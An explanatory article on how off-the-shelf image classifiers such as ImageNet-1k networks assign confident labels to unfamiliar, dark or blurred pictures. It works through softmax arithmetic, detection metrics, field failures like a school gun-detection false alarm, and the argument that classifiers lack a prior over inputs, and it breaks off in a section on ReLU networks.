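# How off-the-shelf image classifiers fail on unfamiliar, dark and blurred pictures

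## How a classifier turns any picture into a label and a percentage

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, usually with a percentage beside it. Most people who use one download a network that somebody else has trained, along with its list of labels, and run it unchanged. Such a classifier is called "off-the-shelf". It is right most of the time on pictures that resemble its training photographs. But it also returns a label and a percentage for an object that is not on the list, or for a photograph too dark or blurred for anybody to make out, and the percentage is sometimes very high. One proposed explanation for both failures is that the network has learned which label fits a picture but has no realistic model of which pictures occur. Judging that explanation requires knowing how the percentage is calculated, and the arithmetic is short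 enough to do by hand.

Classifiers of this kind are still heavily used. Hugging Face's *Model card for mobilenetv3_small_100.lamb_in1k* showed 22,936,709 downloads in one month in mid-2026. The network is small, with only 2.55 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One automated system can download the same file thousands of times, so this is not a count of users, but plenty of software evidently still depends on the model.

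### The list of labels

The usual training set is ImageNet-1k, about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) how they assembled it for a yearly competition. The photographs came from Flickr and search engines, and people checked them by hand. Each has exactly one correct label, and no category contains another, so the list cannot include both "dog" and "beagle". For the first competition, the organisers drew categories at random from a much larger collection and removed the obscure ones. The resulting list is lopsided. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, counts 118 dog breeds among the 1,000 labels but only three kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver.

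The classifier has to choose from this closed label set. Every training photograph had its right answer on the list, so training never included a picture for which the right output was no label. Warden, in *What Image Classifiers Can Do About Unknown Objects*, points out that the network has no way to output "I don't know" and no examples from which to learn that answer.

### From pixels to logits to softmax

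MLSysBook's *Image Classification*, a Raspberry Pi tutorial, goes through the whole procedure. The reader downloads a network called MobileNet V2 and a text file of labels, then feeds in a photograph of a cat. The photograph is 1,600 by 1,600 pixels, but the network accepts only 224 by 224, so the program shrinks it. This leaves 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, which give the red, green and blue values of each pixel. Other networks need different preparation. *Models and pre-trained weights*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library PyTorch, warns that the wrong preparation can lower accuracy or produce incorrect outputs. The mistake may not cause an error message, because the network will process any grid of numbers of the right size.

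The network's layers then transform this grid step by step into features, which are numbers that training has shaped to help tell the listed categories apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, divide a classifier into a feature extractor, which produces the features, and one last layer, which turns them into raw scores called logits. The last layer has a separate set of weights for each label. It multiplies the features by those weights and adds up the products to get the label's logit, which can be any number, positive or negative.

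The softmax formula converts the logits z₁ to zₙ, one for each of n labels, into positive numbers that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here exp(z) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The classifier answers with the label that has the largest p, and that p is its confidence. PyTorch's sample program follows these steps, then prints the label and the confidence as a percentage. It does not check whether the picture is of a suitable kind.

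For the cat, the tutorial's program printed tiger cat 37%, Egyptian cat 27%, tabby 16%, lynx 10% and carton 2%. The top score is low mostly because the list has several labels for ordinary cats, rather than because of doubt about the photograph. Tiger cat, Egyptian cat and tabby together took about 80%.

That version of MobileNet has 1,001 outputs, one for each of the thousand ImageNet-1k classes and an extra one for "background". The extra output helps with pictures that fit none of the classes only if training included such pictures, and every photograph in ImageNet-1k belongs to one of the thousand classes.

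### A plate among three labels

Warden used to demonstrate such a network on phones when he worked at the company Jetpac. People would point the phone at a plate and the screen would show "Toilet seat". By his account, the label list had no plates, and the nearest white circular thing on it was a toilet.

Suppose a network has only three labels, toilet seat, mug and laptop, and a photograph of a plate produces logits of 6, 2 and 1. The table shows how the percentages are calculated, first from these logits and then with 5 subtracted from each.

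| Label | Logit | exp(logit) | Percentage | Logit minus 5 | exp(logit minus 5) | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toilet seat | 6 | 403.43 | 97.6% | 1 | 2.718 | 97.6% |
| Mug | 2 | 7.39 | 1.8% | −3 | 0.050 | 1.8% |
| Laptop | 1 | 2.72 | 0.7% | −4 | 0.018 | 0.7% |

Subtracting 5 from every logit leaves the percentages unchanged, because it divides every exponential by about 148 and that factor cancels between the numerator and denominator. The 97.6% therefore depends only on the logit for "toilet seat" being four higher than the one for "mug" and five higher than the one for "laptop". A picture that matches toilet seats strongly can get the same percentage as one that matches nothing well but matches toilet seats least badly.

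The exponential also turns modest leads into high confidence. Raising the top logit from 6 to 7 lifts the confidence to 99.1%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes many high-confidence errors to this fast growth. The effect is weaker when there are more labels. With 999 other labels all at 0, a top logit of 6 gives only 29% confidence, and a logit of 10 gives about 96%.

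Softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, because its output depends only on the gaps between logits. Doubling the plate's logits to 12, 4 and 2 widens those gaps and raises the confidence to 99.96%. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) describes softmax as cancelling the magnitude of the features, which is too strong if read literally.

The common level can carry useful information. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compares two pictures shown to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The network's confidence was 1.0 for a picture from CIFAR-10 and 0.99 for one from SVHN, a collection of house numbers. The logarithm of the sum in the softmax denominator, which keeps the common level, was 11.19 for the CIFAR-10 picture and 7.11 for the house number. The paper calls the negative of this logarithm the energy.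 For the plate, the logarithm is 6.02, and it drops to 1.02 after the subtraction of 5 that left the percentages unchanged.

Evidence conflicts on whether familiar pictures produce larger feature magnitudes than unfamiliar ones. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that they did in small-scale experiments. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) describes a method based on the opposite finding, that unknown objects have larger magnitudes on large-scale data. The gaps between logits, which softmax preserves, are also informative. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that the top logit generally exceeds the rest by more for familiar pictures than for unfamiliar ones.

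### What the percentage would have to mean

People read "97.6%" as a chance of being right. It deserves that reading only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence agrees with the share of its answers that are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should turn out correct. (A single figure, the calibration error, summarises how far a classifier departs from this.)

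A classifier can be calibrated on one set of pictures and not on another. If the three-label network is shown only plates, every answer is wrong, so a calibrated confidence would be zero. Softmax cannot produce that, because the largest of three positive numbers that sum to one is at least a third. With 1,000 labels the minimum is 0.1%, which is low enough in practice to indicate that no label fits. But the network would have to produce nearly equal logits, which Hendrycks and Gimpel note is uncommon for unfamiliar pictures.

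A high score is also different from a confident-sounding sentence. When an app displays "This is a toilet seat", a programmer wrote the sentence in advance and the classifier supplied only the noun, so the wording would be just as firm if the score were 40%. When a chatbot writes that it is certain, the certainty is in its wording and may not be based on a softmax over a list of objects.

### Missing categories and degraded pictures

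Researchers call a picture out-of-distribution when the training data contained few or no pictures of its kind. The term covers two situations that need different responses.

In the first case, the picture's category is not among the classifier's labels, so every label it can give is wrong, however sharp and well lit the picture is. Researchers call this semantic shift. Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained to separate cats from dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) concludes that the model should make no prediction in such cases.

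In the second case, the picture is degraded. For example, somebody photographs a mug in a dark kitchen or with a shaking hand. A right answer exists, because "mug" is on the classifier's list of labels. This is one form of covariate shift, a change in how pictures look that doesn't change their labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates covariate shift with a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night.

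"Leaves their labels alone" is hard to apply to the photograph of a mug in the dark kitchen. If the photograph is merely dim, the mug is still visible and the classifier should answer "mug". If it is entirely black, nothing in the pixels distinguishes the mug from a laptop, even though a mug was in front of the lens. Somewhere between the two, the classifier should switch from answering to refusing, and no definition fixes where. Wang and colleagues see a tension between answering and refusing, since a system that refuses every unusual-looking picture also loses answers it would have got right. They propose a measure of accuracy that takes account of both.

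Test sets have followed the same division. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-O, photographs of things outside the 1,000 categories, and ImageNet-A, awkward photographs of things inside them. ImageNet-A belongs with covariate shift, although its photographs are not dark or blurred. Many tests mix the two situations, and a photograph of a plate in a dark kitchen belongs to both.

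### Scoring a detector

A program that refuses some pictures needs a number for each picture, called the detector score, and a threshold to compare it with. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, and the program refuses a picture when that confidence is too low. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* still describes this method as the de facto default in 2026. Papers often use two measures of how well a detector score works.

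AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random familiar picture gets a higher score than a random unfamiliar one. If three familiar pictures score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.3, there are six pairs to compare. The familiar picture scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

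AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the percentages are absurd. In 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a small network trained on handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. A user who saw only that figure could not have known the input was noise. Confidence still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits tended to score even higher.

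The false-positive rate at 95% acceptance, or FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar pictures that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. A lower rate is better. For example, if the detector accepts four out of ten unfamiliar pictures at that threshold, its FPR95 is 40%.

FPR95 and AUROC can give quite different impressions of the same experiment. Liu and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network on six collections of unfamiliar pictures and cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33% by replacing confidence with their energy score. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six collections. Wang and colleagues saw a similarly small AUROC gain on small data sets, from 0.916 with confidence to 0.925 with the largest raw logit. More recently, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) worked with a larger data set, ImageNet-1k. In *Out-of-Distribution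 Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, they report that combining the largest logit with other high logits lowered FPR95 by 6.73%.

Neither measure depends on how often unfamiliar pictures turn up, but that frequency matters a good deal on a phone, because people point phones at anything. If 900 of 1,000 pictures are unfamiliar and the FPR95 is 33%, the detector accepts 95 familiar pictures and 297 unfamiliar ones. About three-quarters of the pictures it accepts therefore show things the classifier cannot name.

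Both measures also require pictures already sorted into familiar and unfamiliar, which only controlled tests can supply. Users' reports, like the one about the plate, show which mistakes happen in ordinary use but seldom how often. Mathematical arguments can show what softmax or a given kind of training permits, but not what a particular network will do with a particular dark photograph. Measurements on phones, Raspberry Pis and microcontrollers include the effects of the camera and the compressed network, which tests on a desktop computer usually leave out.

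## What people reported when they used these classifiers outside the laboratory

In 2017 Hackaday, a website for hardware hobbyists, published instructions for a talking camera. It consisted of a Raspberry Pi 3 (a bare computer about the size of a bank card), a camera, a push button, a speaker and a phone-charger battery. The talking camera ran Inception-v3, a Google network trained on ImageNet-1k, as downloaded. When somebody pressed the button, the program took a photograph, and about ten seconds later a synthetic voice said "I saw a", followed by the top label.

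The camera identified water bottles and coffee mugs correctly every time, and it usually recognised a mobile phone, though it sometimes labelled it "iPod". When the builder pointed the camera at himself or herself, the label was "tobacco shop" in the office and "sweatshirt" in front of a blank wall. It changed to "tee shirt" when the builder took off the sweatshirt, and to "swim trunks" when the tee shirt came off too, although the picture showed only a bare chest and a head.

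ImageNet-1k has no ordinary label for a person, so the network could only name something else. Two of the four answers were right, since the builder was wearing a sweatshirt and then a tee shirt. The builder attributed the answer of tobacco shop to the shelves of equipment in the background. The answer of trunks is odder, because nothing in the picture looked like trunks. Presumably most bare-chested people in the training photographs were wearing them.

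One reader built a copy, pointed it at a bookcase and posted the log in the comments. The top five labels were medicine chest at 11.1%, monitor at 6.4%, desk and television at 5.3% each, and soap dispenser at 3.1%. "Bookcase" is one of the thousand available labels, but it must have scored below 3.1%. The top five together took only 31% of the total, low enough for anyone reading the log to conclude that the network had no good answer.

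But the finished camera's code discards those scores, so the voice would have announced a medicine chest without giving one. Nobody heard it, because the reader's copy wasn't yet passing the label to the speech program. Reading out the score as well would be an easy change. Choosing a minimum score for reading out a label is harder, because the cat photograph in the Raspberry Pi tutorial got a sensible answer at only 37%.

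### Demonstration phones and a plant-disease app

Jetpac's demonstration phones ran AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Warden recalls that people handed one would point it at their own faces and get the labels "Oxygen mask" or "Seat belt". He attributes this to the training photographs. Most of those with these labels also had a face in them, so the network had learned to treat a face as evidence of a mask or a belt.

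ImageNet-1k has a class called "plate", but it means a meal served on a plate. It is therefore debatable whether the empty plate classified as "Toilet seat" is an example of a missing category.

These mistakes undermined the demonstrations. Warden says Jetpac had a lot of trouble convincing people how big an advance AlexNet was. The competition results did not reveal the problem. Hackaday quotes a test of the later Inception-v3 in which the network's five best guesses all missed on 3.46% of photographs, against 5% for humans, but every photograph in that test showed something on the list of labels. Networks have improved a good deal since, but any classifier that uses the ImageNet-1k labels still has no general label for people.

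Warden wrote about this because of a question from PlantVillage, whose phone app diagnoses crop diseases. The app, which used a specialised classifier rather than a general one, gave good results on leaves but reported a damaged crop when somebody pointed it at a computer keyboard. According to Warden, this result would not surprise a computer-vision researcher but shocks most other people.

His main advice is to use the classifier only in situations that match its training. Product design can help with this. For example, an app can tell people what to point the camera at before it runs the classifier, as banking apps do when they ask for a photograph of a cheque.

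He also suggests a gating model, a second classifier that runs before the main one. For PlantVillage, it would be trained only to tell leaves from a random selection of other photographs. If it found nothing like a plant, the app would stop and display a message that there were no crops in the picture. Apps that scan credit cards often use a similar model to check for blur or bad alignment, and ask the user to try again if they find either. Warden prefers this to adding an "unknown" label to the main network, partly because it is hard to decide which pictures should go under that label.

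Warden reports no test of the leaf gate. The gate would also be a classifier, with two labels, so it too could misclassify a picture unlike anything in its training set. Still, telling leaves from keyboards is much easier than telling one leaf disease from another.

### A quality check in Thai clinics

Google used something like a gate in Thailand, in a specialised classifier that checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina caused by diabetes. Nurses had been taking these photographs and sending them to a specialist elsewhere, and a result could take up to ten weeks. The system was supposed to give one within ten minutes, and it had scored above 90% in accuracy before it reached the clinics.

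Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. The system rejected eye photographs below a certain quality, including more than a fifth of those taken in poorly lit screening rooms. Rejecting a degraded photograph was right, since the alternative was to guess about a patient's eyesight, but the nurse then had to retake the photograph or send the patient home without the quick answer the system was meant to provide.

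*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a later trial that screened 7,651 patients in Thailand between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, and retina specialists checked every image as a precaution. Clinics referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, but that figure doesn't separate referrals for photographs the system could not grade from those for diseased eyes or poor eyesight.

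### Clear pictures of things on the list

Many reported failures involve good photographs of things the classifier has a label for. Abubakar Abid, writing as abidlabs in *What Inception Net Doesn't See*, tried a large number of ordinary pictures on an Inception network through a web page and collected the ones it got wrong. He included a picture only if its correct class was among the network's 1,000 labels. The table lists his eight examples with the nearest of those labels.

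| Picture | Nearest label on the list | What Abid reports |
|---|---|---|
| Upside-down car | Several types of car | No car label at all |
| Sliced apple | Granny Smith | Cucumber or another fruit |
| Groom in Pakistani dress | Groom | Missed, though Western-dressed grooms did quite well |
| Long balloon | Balloon | Missed |
| Surgical mask | Mask | Neither "mask" nor "gas mask" |
| Cartoon lion | Lion | Missed |
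| Roomba (a robot vacuum cleaner) | Vacuum | Some other gadget |
| Geese in the sky | Goose | Warplane |

His rule holds better for some rows than for others. The only apple on the list is the Granny Smith, so a sliced red apple arguably has no label, and whether a surgical mask belongs under "mask" depends on what the people who checked the training photographs had in mind. The geese, the lion and the groom are clear cases. Each had a correct label and was easy to see, but appeared in a position, style or costume that the training photographs seldom showed. An "unknown" label would not help with these, because the correct output for a picture of geese is "goose".

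Backgrounds also cause errors. In *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep*, Shane (2018) describes sending landscape photographs to a Microsoft Azure service that writes a caption and a set of tags. It labeled empty green hillsides as containing sheep every time she gave it that kind of landscape. She zoomed in to make sure there weren't any. The service also tagged one wet hillside "rainbow".

When the sheep were somewhere unusual, the labels changed with the surroundings. The programs labeled sheep indoors as cats, sheep on leashes as dogs, and sheep dyed orange as flowers. They labeled goats in a tree as birds or possibly giraffes. Shane collected many such examples in a Twitter thread, mostly using another captioning program, NeuralTalk2, rather than Microsoft's.

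The service that tagged an empty hillside "sheep" could attach several tags or few and did not have to include that one, so a closed label set cannot explain the error. Shane's explanation is that the training photographs showed so many sheep in green fields that the network learned the field along with the animal. If so, the network had learned a real regularity about which things appear together in photographs, but one that does not hold for pictures of empty fields.

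### Cameras that look for one thing

Wildlife cameras and school security cameras often use an object detector instead of a classifier. An object detector searches a picture for particular kinds of object and gives each one it finds a position, a label and a score. (The "detector score" used for refusing pictures is unrelated.) Unlike an ordinary classifier, an object detector can report that it found nothing, but it still raises false alarms.

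On a conservation technology forum, Kim (2024) reports going through millions of images and finding that the detector sometimes labeled streaks of spider web or rain as people. The detector was a large version of YOLOv6 with about 59 million parameters, while many models that run on the camera itself have around a million. The confidence score in the example Kim posted was not especially high, but Kim had often seen "very high confidence scores" on similar mistakes, even from good models, though better models made fewer of them. Kim does not say how many errors there were, so the error rate is unknown.

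Kim's theory is that the network had learned to recognize a person as a vertical shape with a lump on top and parts sticking out at the sides, so it could mistake a slanting streak of rain for an arm. Another forum member countered with a 2018 paper, which found that such networks respond to texture and small pieces of outline but not to an object's overall shape. That paper tested AlexNet and VGG-19, both much older than YOLOv6, so it doesn't settle what happened here. Kim planned to add bags and broom handles to the training pictures, which would test the theory.

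The best-documented false alarm of this kind happened at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025. Omnilert Gun Detect, which searches the county schools' security-camera footage for visible firearms, flagged a 16-year-old holding a bag of crisps. According to a lawsuit described in *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. Omnilert staff then looked at the picture and forwarded it. A company spokesperson told CBS News that the image closely resembled a gun (*Baltimore County students sue over AI system*).

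Headlines said the system had mistaken crisps for a gun. Maryland's inspector general for education attributed the alert more specifically to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers at hip or pocket level, The Baltimore Banner reports. Matthews adds that the object's reflective surface played a part. The hand may have been hard for anyone to judge from a still image, but the school officials who reviewed the alert recognised a bag of crisps, according to the complaint quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* (2026).

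Those officials cancelled the alert by 7:06 p.m., two minutes after it went out. At 7:17 the school's principal passed the original alert to a police officer attached to the school, and police began to arrive at 7:23. According to the complaint, officers, many with guns drawn, handcuffed the student and three friends. No court has yet ruled on the complaint's allegations. The principal told investigators about not noticing the cancellation until afterwards. The inspector general found that someone who zoomed in on the picture on a phone could easily miss the text message cancelling the alert. The talking camera had a harmless version of the same flaw, because the label reached the user without the information that should have qualified it.

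The investigation also produced counts, which is unusual. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. Of the alerts forwarded to the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% needed a call to the police. Combining these figures, fewer than 4 in every 10,000 flagged objects needed such a call. The lawsuit uses the police-call figure to claim a false-positive rate of more than 99%, but Matthews points out that this rate is too high, since some alerts involved replica guns or objects that did deserve a closer look.

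Even so, most of the alerts were not emergencies, which can happen with software that seldom makes a mistake on any one camera. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News, in *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, that the county gets 12 false positives a day, and the inspector general counted 9,500 cameras. If both figures are right, the average camera raises a false alarm about once every two years, but real guns in front of school cameras are so rare that false alarms still far outnumber them. Warden similarly points out that a classifier's percentages are based on the assumption that each label turns up as often in use as it did in training.

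Omnilert also accepts false alarms on purpose. It told WMAR-2 News that its system sends anything that could be a firearm to trained reviewers, because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. That threshold is defensible, but it depends on the reviewers, and at other schools they have let false alarms through as well. The AI Incident Database lists another alert in Baltimore County, at Parkville High School in November 2025, after which police found no threat. Jacobs's *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* describes a similar case involving a rival company, ZeroEyes. ZeroEyes had trained its detector on more than 100 types of firearm, and its human analysts are supposed to confirm each alert before anybody calls the police. In a message to parents afterwards, the principal warned against pretending to have a weapon, which suggests that the way the student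 held the clarinet mattered here too.

Gun detection systems miss guns as well as raising false alarms. Omnilert's software was running at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 when a student shot and killed a classmate, but it raised no alert. The company told Undark that the gun never came into view of a camera running the software (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, 2026). If that is correct, improving the network would not have helped.

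### How often, and how confidently

Hardly any of these reports include a confidence score. The score was 11% for the bookcase, according to a log, and 90% for the crisp packet, according to a lawsuit. Discarding answers with low scores would have prevented the first mistake but not the second. The two scores come from different kinds of system, so they cannot show whether wrong answers usually have low scores.

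It is just as hard to work out from these reports how often the classifiers fail. Abid was looking for failures and doesn't say how many pictures he tried to get his eight. People post mistakes like the swim trunks online, but very few would bother to post a coffee mug that the camera labelled correctly. The Thai clinics and the Maryland inspector general could produce counts because somebody had recorded the routine cases as well as the embarrassing ones, but both were dealing with specialised systems. To measure the error rate of a general ImageNet-1k classifier, someone has to choose the pictures before anybody knows which ones it will get wrong.

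The anecdotes are better evidence about users. At Jetpac and on Hackaday, users soon pointed the camera at people, whom the label list barely covers. The Hackaday builder also watched visitors to hobbyist workshops carry the device around and try it on everything they saw. A company that ships such a classifier should expect pictures of things that aren't on the list from the first day.

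## The argument that the classifier lacks a prior over inputs

Dupont (2018), in *Passing a Chicken through an MNIST Model*, briefly explains why an ordinary classifier cannot detect such pictures. Dupont trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until it classified about 98% of new digits correctly. The network then classified a photograph of a chicken, shrunk to 32 by 32 grey pixels, as a 5 with 99.9% confidence, higher than its confidence for many real fives.

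On this account, the network has learned p(y | x), the probability of each label y given a picture x. It has learned nothing about p(x), the probability that a picture like x turns up at all, which is the prior over inputs. A system with both could check p(x) first and reject the chicken before working out a digit. The argument has four steps:

1. Training fits the network's answers to the labels of the training pictures, and of no others.
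2. The training procedure therefore puts no constraint on the answer for kinds of picture that the training set never contained.
3. Softmax must still divide 100% among the listed labels.
4. A system that also knew how probable each picture was could recognise an unfamiliar one and withhold its answer.

The argument doesn't show that the classifier will be highly confident about unfamiliar pictures, though people often add that claim. All four steps would also be true of a network that, when shown the chicken, assigned a probability of 10% to each of the ten digits.

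### What training constrains

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. Classifiers normally use the cross-entropy loss, which for one picture is minus the natural logarithm of the softmax value on the right label. Giving the right label 97.6% costs 0.024, and giving it 1% costs 4.6. Training tries to reduce the average cost, which is

average loss = −Σₓ p(x) Σᵧ p(y | x) log q(y | x)

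Here q(y | x) is the network's softmax output, and p(x) is the probability of the picture x in the training data. The loss weights each picture by p(x), so a picture with p(x) = 0 adds nothing to the loss, whatever the network outputs for it.

The three-label network gave a plate a 97.6% probability of being a "toilet seat". Another network could match its outputs on every training picture but give the plate a probability of one third for each label. Both would have exactly the same training loss, so the training data provide no reason to prefer the less confident one.

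Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) ran an experiment close to this imaginary pair in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. They fixed the last layer's weights in several different arrangements, trained the rest of each network on three kinds of digit, and then tested it on pictures of clothing. Every version classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly. But confidence separated digits from clothing well only when the labels' weights pointed in evenly spread directions, or when the last layer was trained too. The uneven arrangements also had a higher loss, so in this case the safer networks did have a lower loss, though the loss depended only on the digits.

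Indirect effects like this are common because the same weights process every picture. Adjusting them for toilet seats also changes the output for plates, even though the loss doesn't measure that output. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed what happens when the loss also measures the output for unfamiliar pictures. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. For another, they made half of every training batch out of smoothed random noise and penalised any confidence about it. The table gives the average confidence of each network.

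| Pictures | Ordinary training | Training with noise added |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100, which has other categories | 76.4% | 76.1% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% |

With ten labels, the lowest possible confidence is 10%, so the penalty worked exactly as intended on noise. It also helped a lot with house numbers, but it made almost no difference for photographs of things outside the ten labels, which are what people are likely to take with a phone. Both networks misclassified 8.87% of the test photographs, so ordinary accuracy did not show that they differed.

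These results support the second step, with the qualification that the answer for an unfamiliar picture isn't arbitrary, even though the loss doesn't directly constrain it. On average, even the ordinary network was less confident about each unfamiliar kind of picture in the table than about its own test photographs. But when the researchers altered the noise specifically to raise the network's confidence, its average confidence reached 100%.

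### A percentage that assumes the answer is listed

The third step is simple arithmetic. It suggests that the plate's 97.6% for "toilet seat" might be quite reasonable if the object had to be a toilet seat, a mug or a laptop. The mistake is to assume that it must be one of these, and the network has no way to check that assumption.

Pearce and colleagues describe two reasons for a digit classifier to be uncertain. The picture may show a figure halfway between a 1 and a 7, or it may show a shirt. Training can teach the network to assign low confidence to the ambiguous figure, because the training set contains such figures with both labels, but it can't do the same for the shirt, because the training set contains no shirts.

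A confidence threshold does not distinguish between these two cases. The Raspberry Pi tutorial's cat, which several labels fitted, got only 37%, while the plate got 97.6%, so any threshold between the two would reject the cat and accept the plate. Li and colleagues argue that such errors are irreducible for detectors based on uncertainty, because uncertainty about which label fits does not measure whether the kind of picture is unfamiliar. They similarly criticise detectors that measure how far a picture's features lie from the training features, since a familiar kind of object can also have unusual features.

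### Class frequencies are a different prior

The prior over inputs is easily confused with the class prior, p(y), which is how often each label occurs. Warden gives the example of dog breeds in an American city. Rare breeds make up a far larger share of the dog pictures in ImageNet than of the dogs in a dog park, so the classifier reports rare breeds too often.

This is fairly easy to correct. Suppose a network that trained on equal numbers of two similar breeds gives a dog 60% for the rare one and 40% for the common one, and that in the local park the common breed is 99 times as frequent. Multiplying each percentage by its breed's relative frequency gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.4 × 99 = 39.6. Dividing by their total, 40.2, turns these back into percentages: about 1.5% for the rare breed and 98.5% for the common one. The answer has changed, and nobody had to retrain the network. (The calculation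 assumes that each breed looks much the same in the park as in the training photographs.)

Warden gives the extreme case of an animal classifier that has a penguin label but runs in the Amazon jungle. Every penguin it reports there is presumably a mistake, and setting the prior frequency of penguins to zero removes all such reports.

The same method fails on the plate. If toilet seats are 1,000 times rarer in kitchens than mugs and laptops, the three-label network's top answer changes from "toilet seat" to "mug", with mug at 70%, laptop at 26% and toilet seat at 4%. No choice of frequencies can produce "plate", because the method only multiplies the percentages of labels already on the list.

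Bayes' rule shows how the two priors are related:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

The class prior p(y) depends only on the label, so correcting for it means adding a fixed number to each label's logit, about 4.6 for the common breed. The prior over inputs, p(x), is the same for every label for a given picture, so it cancels when the classifier compares labels. A network can therefore rank the listed labels perfectly without estimating p(x).

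### Mixing in a background source

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, put the missing quantity back with a formula. They suppose that each picture comes from one of two sources. One source produces pictures like the training set, and for these the network's softmax output q(y | x) applies. The other is a background source, which produces everything else, and for its pictures the best answer is to give each of the M labels an equal share, 1/M. The final confidence is a weighted average:

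p(y | x) = [q(y | x) · p(x | training) + λ · (1/M) · p(x | background)] / [p(x | training) + λ · p(x | background)]

The number λ is how common background pictures are relative to training-like ones. They set it to 1 in their experiments, weighting the two equally, but note that in principle it should depend on how harmful overconfidence is.

If a network with 1,000 labels gives its top label 98%, and the picture is 100 times likelier under the background source than under the training source, the formula gives (0.98 × 1 + 0.001 × 100) / (1 + 100) = 1.08/101, or about 1%. If the picture is 100 times likelier under the training source, the result is 98.001/101, or about 97%. The table adds the cases in between and the results when nine in ten pictures come from the background (λ = 9).

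| How likely the picture is under each source | Confidence, equal weights | Confidence, nine in ten from the background |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times likelier under training | 97% | 90% |
| 10 times likelier under training | 89% | 52% |
| Equally likely | 49% | 10% |
| 10 times likelier under background | 9% | 1.2% |
| 100 times likelier under background | 1.1% | 0.2% |

The formula depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, which avoids a problem with checking p(x) alone. A typical classifier's input picture consists of about 150,000 numbers, so any particular picture is extremely improbable, even a perfect photograph of a mug. A low p(x) is therefore informative only when compared with the same picture's probability under another source.

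The comparison also shows that "which pictures occur" is ambiguous, since it can refer to the pictures people take or to those in the training set. Plates are common in kitchens, so a realistic model of the pictures people take on their phones would give a plate a high probability, and a check on that probability would let it through. The plate is suspicious because it is common in use but rare in the training set. To refuse plates, a classifier therefore needs a model of its own training images, and preferably also one of other pictures.

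The formula works less well on degraded pictures. A mug in a dim kitchen may also be rare in the training set, so the confidence would fall even if the mug is plainly visible and correctly labelled. Giving background pictures equal shares for every label assumes that they have nothing to do with the listed labels, which is wrong here. As Meinke and Hein point out, mixing in equal shares never changes which label comes first, so the answer would still be "mug", but a program that refuses low scores would reject it. For the plate, "toilet seat" would likewise remain the top label, and only a refusal would keep it off the screen.

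So the fourth step is sound if the system has good estimates of both probabilities, which somebody has to supply. Meinke and Hein used a large collection of tiny images from the web to represent all possible pictures. They modelled each source as a sum of 100 bell-shaped clusters, which is rather crude, but its behaviour far from any data can be proved. If the background clusters are all wider than the training clusters, the background source is always more probable far enough from the data, and the confidence falls to 1/M. Networks that generate images are more powerful models, and Dupont had some success with one, but they come with no such guarantee. All of these experiments used pictures of about 32 by 32 pixels or smaller, which is far smaller than a phone photo.

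### A theorem about infinitely bright pictures

There is also a proof that networks built from ReLUs can become extremely confident far from their training data. A ReLU is a unit that replaces a negative number with zero and passes a positive one on unchanged. A network of ReLUs divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit changes in proportion to the changes in the pixel values.

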